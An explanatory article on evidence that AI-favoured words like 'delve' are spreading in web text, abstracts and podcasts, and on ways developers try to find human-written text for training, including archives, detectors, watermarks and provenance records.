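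Word counts on the web can't show whether the rise in language typical of AI comes from chatbots, from people who have picked up their habits, or from both. Bestvater and colleagues report that words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2026 on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Most of the rise came between the first and second halves of 2023, from 12 to 21 uses per 10,000 words, when there were still few such pages to sample. The rate then rose only to 26 by 2026. Em dashes show a clearer trend, rising from 4 to 11 per 10,000 words over the same later period.

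Scientific papers have the same problem. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared word frequencies in more than 15 million abstracts with the trends before ChatGPT. They estimated from the sudden excess of certain words that a language model had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. A jump that large and sudden almost certainly reflects AI use. But the method attributes the whole excess to AI, so if scientists gradually adopt the same words in their own writing, it will count that as AI assistance too.

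Speech offers a better test because people can't usually run a conversation through a chatbot. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT favours became more common after its release. Speakers may have used AI to write some of the talks, so *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) studied 22 million words from unscripted podcasts on science and technology. AI-associated words became moderately more common there too, while their synonyms showed no consistent change.

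This is reasonable evidence that some people's vocabulary has shifted. It doesn't prove that chatbots caused the shift, since words also come into fashion without them. Hosts of technology podcasts probably use AI more than most people, too. A few words are a small part of style, and no study here shows that people have started to prefer the long, heavily formatted answers that many AI judges favour.

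### Finding text that people wrote

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026) that models are smart because of information people put online without AI, and asked what would fuel progress if people stopped creating it. Developers have several ways to look for text written without AI, but each misses some of it.

The safest source is still an archive copy from before ChatGPT, although it contains nothing about later events or discoveries. A website's age is a poor substitute for the copy's age. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 68% already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some had switched from human writers to AI, and others were abandoned domains that new owners had filled with AI text. One of these domains had belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies and later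 hosted posts about the weather and tattoos. Publication dates help only a little, because publishers can falsify them and only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had one.

Detectors work on new text, but they need constant updating. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and their Binoculars-based method detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector detected all 67, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Detection is also worse outside English. Open Pangram found only 36% of the AI text in a test on other languages.

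Filtering with an imperfect detector still helps. Suppose 24% of a crawl is AI-written, and the detector removes 72% of the AI pages and 5% of the human ones. The AI share falls to between 8% and 9%. The remaining AI pages would be the ones the detector scores as most human-like, so they may shift the model's style less than their number suggests. But the detector would also remove pages by people who write like a model, and more people may write this way in future.

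Watermarks mark AI text as a model generates it, usually by making certain word choices slightly more frequent so that software can find the pattern later. A page without a watermark may still be AI-written, because the model's developer may not have added one or paraphrasing may have removed it. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks too easy to evade and suggest certifying human text instead, with cryptographically signed records of where it came from. A signature can prove who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but the author could still have copied the text from a chatbot before signing it.

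The strongest proof of who or what wrote a text comes from observing it being written. AITDNA, a dataset that Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors, contains essays and scientific texts by recruited writers, along with a record of how much of each text a model produced. The writers produced only 95 of the 353 texts without AI. That is enough to check a detector or a judge, but far too little to train a language model.
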